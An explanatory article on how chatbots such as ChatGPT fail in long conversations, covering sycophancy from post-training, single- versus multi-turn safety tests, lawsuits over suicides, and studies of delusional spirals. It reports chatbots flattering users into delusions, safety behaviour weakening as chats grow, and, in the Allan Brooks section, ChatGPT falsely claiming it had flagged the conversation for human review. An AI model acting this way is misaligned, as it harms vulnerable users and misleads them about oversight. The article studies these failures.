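# Chatbot failures in long conversations that users found first

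## How chatbots are trained, tested and used over many messages

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, two of the most widely used, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Both companies test new models before releasing them. In 2025, though, users, their families and reporters described conversations of hundreds or thousands of messages in which chatbots that had passed such tests encouraged delusions, fostered emotional dependence or stopped applying their own safety rules. To understand how a model can pass its tests and still do this, readers need to know how it produces a reply, how its developer shapes its behavior, and what messages it receives in the tests.

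### Turns, context and memory

A turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply. The model writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and all the text it reads before it starts writing is its context. The context begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer that the user normally does not see. The earlier messages and replies come next, followed by the user's latest message, which is only a small part of the context once a conversation is under way.

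The model keeps nothing between replies, so each request has to include the earlier conversation along with the new message. OpenAI's developer documentation calls these requests "independent and stateless" and uses a knock-knock joke as an example. The model can answer "lettuce" with "Lettuce who?" only because its input also contains the user's "Knock knock" and its own "Who's there?"

Each time a chatbot writes a reply, it receives its earlier replies as input, as Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* describes. Suppose the tenth reply in a conversation calls the user's theory of physics a breakthrough. The eleventh reply then continues a text in which the assistant has already said so, and further praise fits that text better than a sudden retraction would. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, are the same at the thousandth message as at the first, unless the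 company replaces the model partway through. Without such a replacement, any difference between the model's early and late behavior has to come from the context or from the element of chance in how it picks words.

The context window is the maximum size of the context. OpenAI lists a window of 128,000 tokens for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the model family behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's larger current models have a window of 1 million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so the GPT-4o window would hold about 320 pages. A passage may not have its full effect even when it fits inside the window. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall get worse as the context fills up, an effect called "context rot".

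When a conversation becomes too long for the context window, the software can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. Claude's app now writes a summary for most paying users. Anthropic says this lets conversations continue indefinitely in most cases, and that the full history is saved and remains available to the model. In a very long chat, the model may therefore be working from a summary of the early messages.

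Each chat used to have its own separate context. OpenAI's *Dreaming* recounts how ChatGPT's memory feature changed that in stages. From April 2024, users could ask ChatGPT to remember a fact, and the software carried a list of these notes into later chats. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without a request from the user, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole feature around that process. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature does not retain every detail of every conversation, and users can correct it or switch it off. When memory is on, a belief or mood from an earlier conversation can enter the context of a new chat without the user typing it again.

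### Post-training and what it rewards

A model that has only learned to continue text does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers train it to do so in a second stage, post-training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in two steps. First, the developer trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

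The scores combine several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with the Model Spec (its published rules for model behavior) and whether users like the answer. Evidence of what users like can include clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies.

What a model learns depends as much on the weight given to each reward signal as on which signals are used. In an invented example, a user shows the model a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight and approval 20%, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.66. At equal weights the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, and training pushes the model toward flattery even though nobody set out to reward it.

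The resulting fault is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interest. When OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it said the update had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company added that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

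Post-training is also the main tool for alignment. For a consumer chatbot, alignment means that the model behaves as its developer intends and in the user's interest. Developers write down their intentions, OpenAI in the Model Spec and Anthropic in Claude's constitution. The user's interest is harder to observe. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came to do than about how long they spend in the app. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. But visit counts alone can't show whether a person returns every day because the chatbot is useful or because they have formed a harmful habit.

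### Safety training and classifiers

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model which requests to decline and how to respond to someone at risk. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) states that since early 2023 the company has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, respond with empathy and steer the person toward help. Such training makes a safe reply more likely, but it does not give the model a fixed rule that applies the same way in every context.

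For that reason, companies add classifiers, separate programs that sort text into categories. In ChatGPT, a classifier checks the model's replies and blocks those it identifies as contrary to the safety training, with stricter protection for minors. OpenAI traced some failures to classifiers that underestimated the severity of the content they checked. The company also looks for misuse in stored activity. In September 2026, OpenAI described the safety training, the classifiers and this later review together as its overall approach to safety.

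Developers often test the model without the outer layers, which affects how their results should be read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety scores for the model without its system-level safeguards, to show how the model behaves on its own. Users of the finished product are also protected by classifiers, which may catch some of the model's failures.

### Tests of one message and tests of a conversation

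In a system card, a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers subjects from biological weapons to political bias. Some checks don't appear in system cards. OpenAI's staff also try out each new model by hand, and the company runs A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their ratings and usage with other users'.

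Many of the safety scores in system cards come from single-turn tests, which send the model one message with no earlier conversation and grade its reply. Anthropic defined the term similarly in its August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1. In a harmless example, the user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks whether that is right. The model passes if it answers that the capital is Canberra.

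A multi-turn test grades replies within a conversation of several turns, or the conversation as a whole. For example, a user might ask for the capital of Australia, reject the correct answer, say a teacher taught them otherwise, grow annoyed, and ask again in the sixth message. The model passes if it still answers Canberra. The tester can take the earlier turns from a recording or have a second language model play the user. Grading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so developers commonly use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's replies against a written standard, as in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

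The two kinds of test can give very different numbers for one model. Anthropic's single-turn test for suicide and self-harm counts the share of risky requests to which the reply was harmless. Its multi-turn test has a second model play a user whose persona, aims and tactics the company's policy experts have written, and it counts the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic reports these results for Claude Fable 5.1:

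| Setting | Single-turn: harmless replies | Multi-turn: appropriate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a system prompt | 99.3% | 60% (± 14) |
| Model with the system prompt of the Claude app | 100% | 94% (± 7) |

A model can score almost perfectly on single messages and still fail often over long conversations, even if it gets no worse as it goes on, because one bad reply is enough to fail a whole conversation. Suppose a model answers any risky message safely with probability 0.993, and each reply is independent of the others. The chance of *n* safe replies in a row is then 0.993ⁿ, which is about 60% for 73 replies and about 3% for 500. Real conversations do not consist entirely of risky messages, and replies are not independent, since each one becomes input for the next. But because long conversations give a model more chances to fail, and because the scenarios and grading standards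 behind the two figures differ, the drop from 99.3% to 60% does not measure how far the model deteriorates during a conversation.

Length also changes what the model responds to. In a single-turn test, the context is one message, plus a system prompt if the tester includes one. If a turn fills about a page, a 500-turn conversation fills 500 pages, well past the context window of that 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the chatbot wrote a large part of them. Tests that start from an empty context also leave out what the user may have done by then, such as giving the chatbot a name, telling it about a divorce and spending three weeks working on a theory with it.

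Earlier messages can also change what a later one means. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that some requests look ordinary on their own but read quite differently after signs of distress. For example, a question about the driving time between two cities is routine unless the user has already said that two nights without sleep have made them invincible. A single-turn test can put both facts into one message, but the danger is then far easier to spot than when forty unrelated messages separate them. Some of OpenAI's newer tests address this problem. OpenAI says that in the difficult conversations about self-harm and violence it used to test GPT-6 Astra, typically no single message reveals the user's intent.

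The long conversations that came to light in 2025 went wrong in three main ways. In a delusional spiral, a user's false belief and the chatbot's affirmation of it strengthen each other over a long exchange. Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes it in similar terms. In safeguard weakening, which OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, a model follows safety rules at the start of a conversation but becomes less reliable at following them as the conversation grows.

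## How users, reporters and lawsuits brought the failures to light

In February 2023, two and a half years before OpenAI's acknowledgment of August 2025, Microsoft linked a chatbot's misbehavior to the length of its conversations. The company had just added the chatbot, which was built on OpenAI's technology, to its Bing search engine. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in extended conversations the chatbot made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. On February 17, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new conversation with an empty context. Microsoft began to relax the limit within days.

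Users found that Bing's chatbot became erratic and hostile in long conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns. Nobody reported at the time that the chatbot had built up a user's delusion over weeks, and the limit would have made that very difficult. ChatGPT had no such limit in 2025.

### The emails of March 2025 and the press reports that followed

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders began to receive puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails had alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

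The people who sent these emails were delighted with their conversations, so a company looking for dissatisfied users would have had no reason to pick out their messages. OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI therefore learned of the problem from people who chose to write in, and could not tell how many others were having similar conversations.

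In a Reddit discussion that spring, people described partners and relatives who believed ChatGPT had given them cosmic knowledge or a spiritual mission, and Rolling Stone published interviews with some of those affected in early May. In June, The New York Times reported on a New York accountant whom ChatGPT had encouraged to believe he was living in a simulated reality. In July, The Wall Street Journal reported that Jacob Irwin had gone to hospital after ChatGPT endorsed his theory of faster-than-light travel. In August, the Times published an analysis of the long conversation in which Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula.

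Relatives could see that someone had stopped sleeping or had begun to talk about a mission, but they usually hadn't read the conversation. Reporters who obtained full transcripts could trace which side introduced an idea and how the chatbot replied when the user expressed doubt. By November 2025 the Times had uncovered nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Reporters look for severe cases and distressed families look for reporters, so these cases show that such crises occurred, but not how common they were or how many would have happened without a chatbot.

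### The Raine lawsuit

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Edelson (2026), the law firm that represents the family. It was the first lawsuit of its kind against OpenAI. The Raines brought claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it was not careless.

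OpenAI's initial response, given in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), was to express sympathy and say that it was reviewing the filing. It submitted a formal answer in November. The two sides disagree on what ChatGPT did, on what caused the death and on who was responsible for preventing it:

| Issue | What the Raines allege | What OpenAI answers |
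|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's conduct | It presented itself as the only confidant who understood Adam, isolated him from his family, discussed methods of suicide and helped him plan his death | It directed him to seek help more than 100 times |
| Cause of death | The "predictable result of deliberate design choices" | ChatGPT did not cause the death; Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, and any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of the product |
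| Responsibility for stopping the conversations | OpenAI's monitoring flagged the danger, and the company could have ended the conversations but did not | The terms of use require parental consent for minors and forbid users to seek help with self-harm or to circumvent safeguards |

Some of these statements are compatible. The Raines' lawyers count more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. These counts don't separate replies that encourage suicide from replies that give a suicide hotline number, so some of the 1,275 may be among the 100 or more referrals that OpenAI cites. But 100 good replies would not make up for a few that helped with a plan. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline to Adam and also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. A court would have to weigh the transcripts as a whole, including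 the order of the replies.

Sources also disagree about when Adam began discussing suicide with ChatGPT. The Raines allege that it was discussing methods with him by January 2025, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the conversations about suicide began in March. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 25 cannot explain what happened, because Adam had died two weeks earlier.

Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that the family's lawyers also intend to prove that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market for commercial gain. Transcripts alone cannot settle that allegation, because it concerns what OpenAI knew and tested before release and so depends on internal documents and employees' testimony.

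### What OpenAI conceded on August 26, 2025

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on the day the Raines sued. The post did not name them. OpenAI had planned to say more about users in distress after its next major update, but did so sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases."

OpenAI's central admission was that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and can sometimes be less reliable in long ones, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline when the user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

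OpenAI was saying that the conversation between an earlier reply and a later one can make the later one less safe. That is a stronger claim than saying a long conversation gives ChatGPT more chances to make a mistake.

OpenAI also said it was researching ways for the model to respond appropriately when a user expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another. Even a model that behaved well throughout each chat could miss signs of danger spread across several.

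OpenAI conceded less about delusions. It gave the example of a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep, and said that ChatGPT might not recognize the danger and "could subtly reinforce it" by exploring the idea with curiosity. That failure can happen in response to a single message, and OpenAI did not say that long conversations made it worse or that ChatGPT had drawn anyone into a delusion over weeks. It also named emotional reliance as an area for improvement, without connecting it to conversation length.

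In the statement, OpenAI gave no figures for how many messages it takes before safeguards weaken, how often they weaken or by how much. It said that GPT-5, its new default model, had reduced undesirable responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. Without the underlying rates or the lengths of the conversations, readers cannot tell whether that improvement extends to the weakening of safeguards in long conversations. OpenAI also did not accept that ChatGPT had caused any death, or say whether its tests before release had covered long conversations.

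OpenAI also did not say when it had discovered the weakness. "We have learned over time" could mean over several years or over the summer of 2025. The timing matters to the families, who allege that OpenAI sold a product it knew to be dangerous, and for deciding who found the failure first.

### The litigation since November 2025

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. Four of the seven had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o prematurely despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Brooks and Irwin, whose stories had already appeared in the press, were among the surviving plaintiffs.

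On November 14, the lawyers then petitioned for a single judge to hear the seven cases and the Raines'. In the petition, which is attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they allege that GPT-4o harmed all eight people in or after April 2025. They attribute the harm to the same design features, including a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike expressions of empathy, sycophancy, and a tendency to prolong conversations. They describe the harm in the Brooks case as AI-related delusional disorder, and in the suits over deaths they also allege suicidal ideation.

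The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* cautions that a petition is an argument for one side. Much of the similarity between the seven new complaints also comes from their shared lawyers, so they are weaker evidence of a common cause than seven independent accounts would be. The underlying transcripts may still support a common cause.

Attention widened beyond suicide and OpenAI in December, when dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. The letter, which created no new legal duty, asked the companies to test for such outputs before releasing a model, let independent auditors examine their systems and notify users who had been exposed to harmful replies.

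That month the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Police said her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself in August. According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Adams was not the user, so her case raises the question of what a developer owes to people outside the conversation. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg declined to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over the two deaths, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled that the state cases would not resolve all of the federal suit's claims, but he did not decide whether those claims are true.

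Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition for coordination on February 3, 2026. By then, more cases had been added, and the twelve cases became *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge manages the evidence and legal motions for related suits from different counties, but the suits can still be tried separately. OpenAI had supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, had opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over.

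On August 4, 2026, that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs of four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). New suits had continued to arrive. In June, a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In July, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

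The busiest week for lawsuits came in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 complaints filed on October 13 and 14. Eight came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, following a similar suit by Florida in June. They mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, for claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The harms they cite include encouragement of delusions and suicide, and they present sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they too amount to a single argument.

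Four of the other complaints came from individuals in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT, without prompting, drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them. The conversations in which he allegedly voiced suicidal thoughts began in late March 2026, seven months after OpenAI promised stronger safeguards. If the allegations are true, the improvements made by then did not protect him.

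But the Habib case may not be an example of safeguard weakening. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months, while some of the 2025 cases involved thousands of messages. The chatbot might have responded badly even in a short conversation. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing its replies to similar messages at the start and end of a chat, not just knowing that the outcome was harmful.

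By December 1, 2026, the San Francisco proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service remains a central open legal question. OpenAI argues that it is a service, so strict product liability would not apply. The families reply that choices such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety are product defects. Press coverage up to that date reports no ruling on this question in the San Francisco proceeding and no trial date.

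In an earlier case, a mother alleged that her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming addicted to Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI-generated characters. Winston & Strawn explain that the federal court had to consider the same distinction. In May 2025, the court allowed most of the family's claims to proceed, but its decision does not bind a California state court.

The evidence gathered before trial may matter more to the history of these failures than the verdicts will. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to question at least 20 OpenAI employees and collect terabytes of records, which could show when the company learned that its safeguards weakened in long conversations.

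### In what sense users were first

Users may be the first to find a failure that a company has suspected for years but never measured. Here, finding a failure means observing it in a real conversation. Suspecting it means arguing beforehand that it could happen, perhaps because part of it has already appeared. Measuring it before release means testing for it early enough for the developer to weigh the result when deciding whether to launch.

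**Delusional spirals.** Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, gave the clearest early warning in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, where he asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He reasoned that chatbot replies feel so much like a real person's, even though the user knows they come from a machine, that the contradiction might feed delusional thinking. He gave examples of delusions such a user might develop but had no patients to report. After users and their relatives began to contact him, he returned to the subject in 2025 and described a shift from guesswork to emerging cases.

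Østergaard had foreseen the outcome but proposed a different mechanism. He emphasized how realistic and puzzling chatbots are, while the 2025 cases centered on their tendency to affirm what users believe. Researchers had separately warned about that tendency. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. A sycophancy test does not by itself check for delusional spirals.

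In April 2025, OpenAI had not finished even the simpler test, for sycophancy, though it had already identified sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid. Kwon's remark about the March emails indicates that the company had not recognized the behavior before users wrote in. So although researchers had already suspected delusional spirals, users were the first to find them at scale, and no developer is known to have measured them before release.

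Such warnings are easy to overrate in hindsight. Researchers have predicted many harms from AI, and a company cannot delay a product over every prediction. Østergaard did not estimate how often delusions would occur, so OpenAI could not have judged from his editorial how much weight to give the risk. That is a fair defense of the company's failure to foresee the 2025 cases in detail, but a weaker defense of its failure to test for sycophancy, which OpenAI itself had named as a fault and which a competitor had been able to test for since 2022.

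**Emotional reliance.** Warnings about this problem were older and came from inside OpenAI. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the company supplied a language model to Replika, an app in which users create AI friends. Many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI at the time, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about these posts.

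His colleague Gretchen Krueger tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI's staff then debated whether to allow such uses. Krueger and others considered Replika's use of the technology too risky, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later said that harm to some users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

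Signs of emotional attachment reappeared before the lawsuits over GPT-4o. In 2024, outside testers of ChatGPT's new voice mode thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" when the tests ended. That prompted OpenAI to study emotional attachment with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, its first such study of ChatGPT users. In March 2025, the month of the puzzling emails, they reported that the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes.

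The safety researchers on the study proposed that ChatGPT encourage people to take breaks during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough to act on, and the proposal lapsed until months later, when reports of severe effects on users had emerged. The objection had some merit, since a link between heavy use and poor outcomes does not show which causes the other. But a break reminder is a mild intervention and needs less proof than withdrawing a product.

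OpenAI had suspected emotional reliance for about five years and had begun to measure it in a live product before the press reports of summer 2025. But its study of attachment came after GPT-4o's launch, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model. Users came first only in that the evidence started with them, in the Replika forums of 2020 and the ChatGPT conversations of 2025. The lawsuits added allegations of how severe the consequences could be for individuals.

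**Safeguard weakening.** Microsoft's 2023 limit shows that a major company had publicly connected long conversations with unreliable behavior. The episode led OpenAI employees to discuss how misaligned models might manipulate people. Neither fact establishes that anyone had seen a model follow its suicide safeguards early in a conversation and abandon them later. Krueger's 2020 tests don't establish this either, because a model that gives dangerous guidance from the start has no reliable safeguard that could weaken.

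The public learned of this failure from OpenAI on the day of the Raine lawsuit. Users and their families brought forward the cases that prompted the disclosure, but OpenAI may have observed the weakness before they did, in its own tests or in conversations it reviewed. Its phrase "over time" suggests that it had at least some prior knowledge. The public record contains the least evidence on whether OpenAI had measured the weakness before releasing GPT-4o.

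## Reinforcement of delusions

Psychiatrists distinguish a delusion from an ordinary false belief by how firmly the person holds it. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Someone who thinks they have found a new law of physics, but drops the idea when a physicist shows them the error, is mistaken but not delusional. Delusions can be persecutory (others are watching me or plotting against me), grandiose (I have special powers or importance) or erotomanic (a particular person is in love with me).

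*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population. Those that need treatment differ in how firmly people hold them, how much time people spend thinking about them and how much distress they cause. A chatbot could therefore do harm without introducing any new idea, by making a person more convinced of a passing thought and less able to put it aside.

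A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which the chatbot's agreement makes the user more confident in a delusion, and the user's next message then draws more agreement. A single reply that agrees with a delusion is also a failure, even if no spiral follows. Spirals can happen to users who have no diagnosis and no delusion at the start.

### Where ordinary conversation ends

Researchers who study chat logs cannot examine the user, so they have to judge from the text. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be the first in-depth study of such logs, labeled a message as delusional thinking if its writer seemed sincerely to believe something physically impossible, logically impossible or extremely implausible. That standard works well for a user who claims telepathic powers, but many conversations are harder to classify.

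Flattery is the most common related failure. A chatbot that calls a mediocre poem superb usually only inflates the user's opinion of the poem. In one of the logs, a chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Said once, this is ordinary exaggeration. It becomes part of a spiral if the user spends their savings on patents and treats each new compliment as confirmation, even if the compliments never get more extravagant.

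When a user and a chatbot write fiction together, the user knows that what they write is untrue. One participant in the study began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. At some point in that log, lines of dialogue became statements of belief, possibly without any change in wording.

A chatbot's factual error is normally easy to correct, but it can lead to a delusion, depending on how the chatbot and user respond to contrary evidence afterward. Another participant came to believe, starting from the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics, that they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. In a different log, a user brought articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence against a theory about AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed this evidence.

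Delusions are hardest to distinguish from beliefs that are unusual but reasonable. A good chatbot should be able to help someone pursue an unlikely invention or a minority religion, and the study's coding rules exclude widely held beliefs such as astrology and the common religions. Beliefs about AI sentience are harder to classify. Thoughtful people disagree about whether a chatbot might have feelings, and a user who wonders about it is in a very different state from one who is certain that they personally awakened the chatbot and that its developer is hunting them for it. The study's code for users who imply that the chatbot is sentient covers both, and even includes questions such as "Do you feel angry?", so some of its rates for "delusional" content are broader than the word suggests.

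Journalists often call these episodes "AI psychosis". The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* says this is not a clinical diagnosis. Most press accounts of chatbot users describe only delusions, while psychosis can also include hallucinations, disorganized speech and difficulty functioning. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which describes a symptom without specifying a diagnosis. "AI psychosis" also implies that AI caused the illness, which a news report cannot establish.

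### The Allan Brooks conversation

Delusional spirals often begin with practical use. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues studied 17 cases reported in the press, some of which progressed from harmless everyday use to a consuming fixation (described in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. Many had started with productivity or creative work and moved on to emotional support, role-play or joint work on an expansive theory, in which the chatbot sometimes became an intellectual authority for them. Some then contacted outsiders or pursued patents, and some lost sleep or money.

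Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter who later sued OpenAI, was 47 and had no psychiatric history. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who describe his case for a psychiatry podcast, report that he first used ChatGPT to discuss thought experiments. The discussion led to a formula that he believed was a great discovery.

Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real and whether the chatbot was just hyping him up, and it reassured him more than fifty times. His questions were sensible, but ChatGPT was the wrong source to ask because its context was already full of its own praise.

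The stakes rose as Brooks grew more confident. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, reports that ChatGPT led him to believe that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger and that the world's fate depended on what he did next. A mistake about mathematics had become an emergency, which gave him a reason to keep going. The conversation ran to more than a million words and took about 300 hours over roughly three weeks, or 14 hours a day. Even at one token per word, that is nearly eight times what fits into a context window of 128,000 tokens, so by the end the model could not have been reading the whole conversation, including its harmless beginning.

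Brooks escaped the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini had not written weeks of praise for the formula, so it had no earlier praise in its context to stay consistent with. But it was also a different model, and it is impossible to tell from one case how much the fresh context mattered and how much the different developer's training did.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the whole transcript. He found that after Brooks realized ChatGPT was taking part in his delusion, it told him it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. It repeatedly said it had submitted "critical flags" and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". None of this was true, because ChatGPT had no such function. The messages were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company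 whether it had added one.

These false reports probably come from the same fault. When an assistant in a text admits to misleading someone, a promise to report the matter is a natural continuation, and the model wrote that promise although it had no way to keep it. ChatGPT's confession to Brooks was therefore as unreliable as its praise.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts. According to Adler, most of the replies were generic or irrelevant, and some explained how to change ChatGPT's personalization settings. Nobody passed the case to the company's Trust & Safety team.

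Adler's most damaging finding is that OpenAI could have noticed the problem without being told. The company had classifiers that could detect when ChatGPT was over-validating a user, but he said their output was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". When Adler applied such classifiers to a sample of 200 messages from the conversation, according to Futurism, they marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. These figures would be more informative if compared with those for ordinary conversations, but they suggest that a program could have flagged this conversation while it was going on. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since strengthened safeguards and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions. Adler wants the company to go further and nudge users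 to end very long chats and start new ones.

Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with diagnosed bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe in April 2025 that he had contacted a conscious being inside OpenAI's software and that the company had killed her. When he told ChatGPT that he planned violence, its first replies appeared to encourage his delusion and his anger. Its safety filters then took effect, and it urged him to seek help. Police shot and killed Taylor the same day when he reportedly charged at them with a knife. Because his illness preceded the conversation, his case is stronger evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion than that it can create one.

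### Chat logs from 19 users

In March 2026, Moore and colleagues released an analysis of 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some participants had answered a survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI. The researchers excluded logs in languages other than English, files they could not easily parse, and logs without signs of delusion.

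The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. Two people wrote or received nearly half of the messages. Nine of the 19 logs featured pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of traveling faster than light, and nine featured AI sentience. Six users developed rituals, such as a coded greeting to check that "their" chatbot was still there. Four believed they had supernatural powers. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

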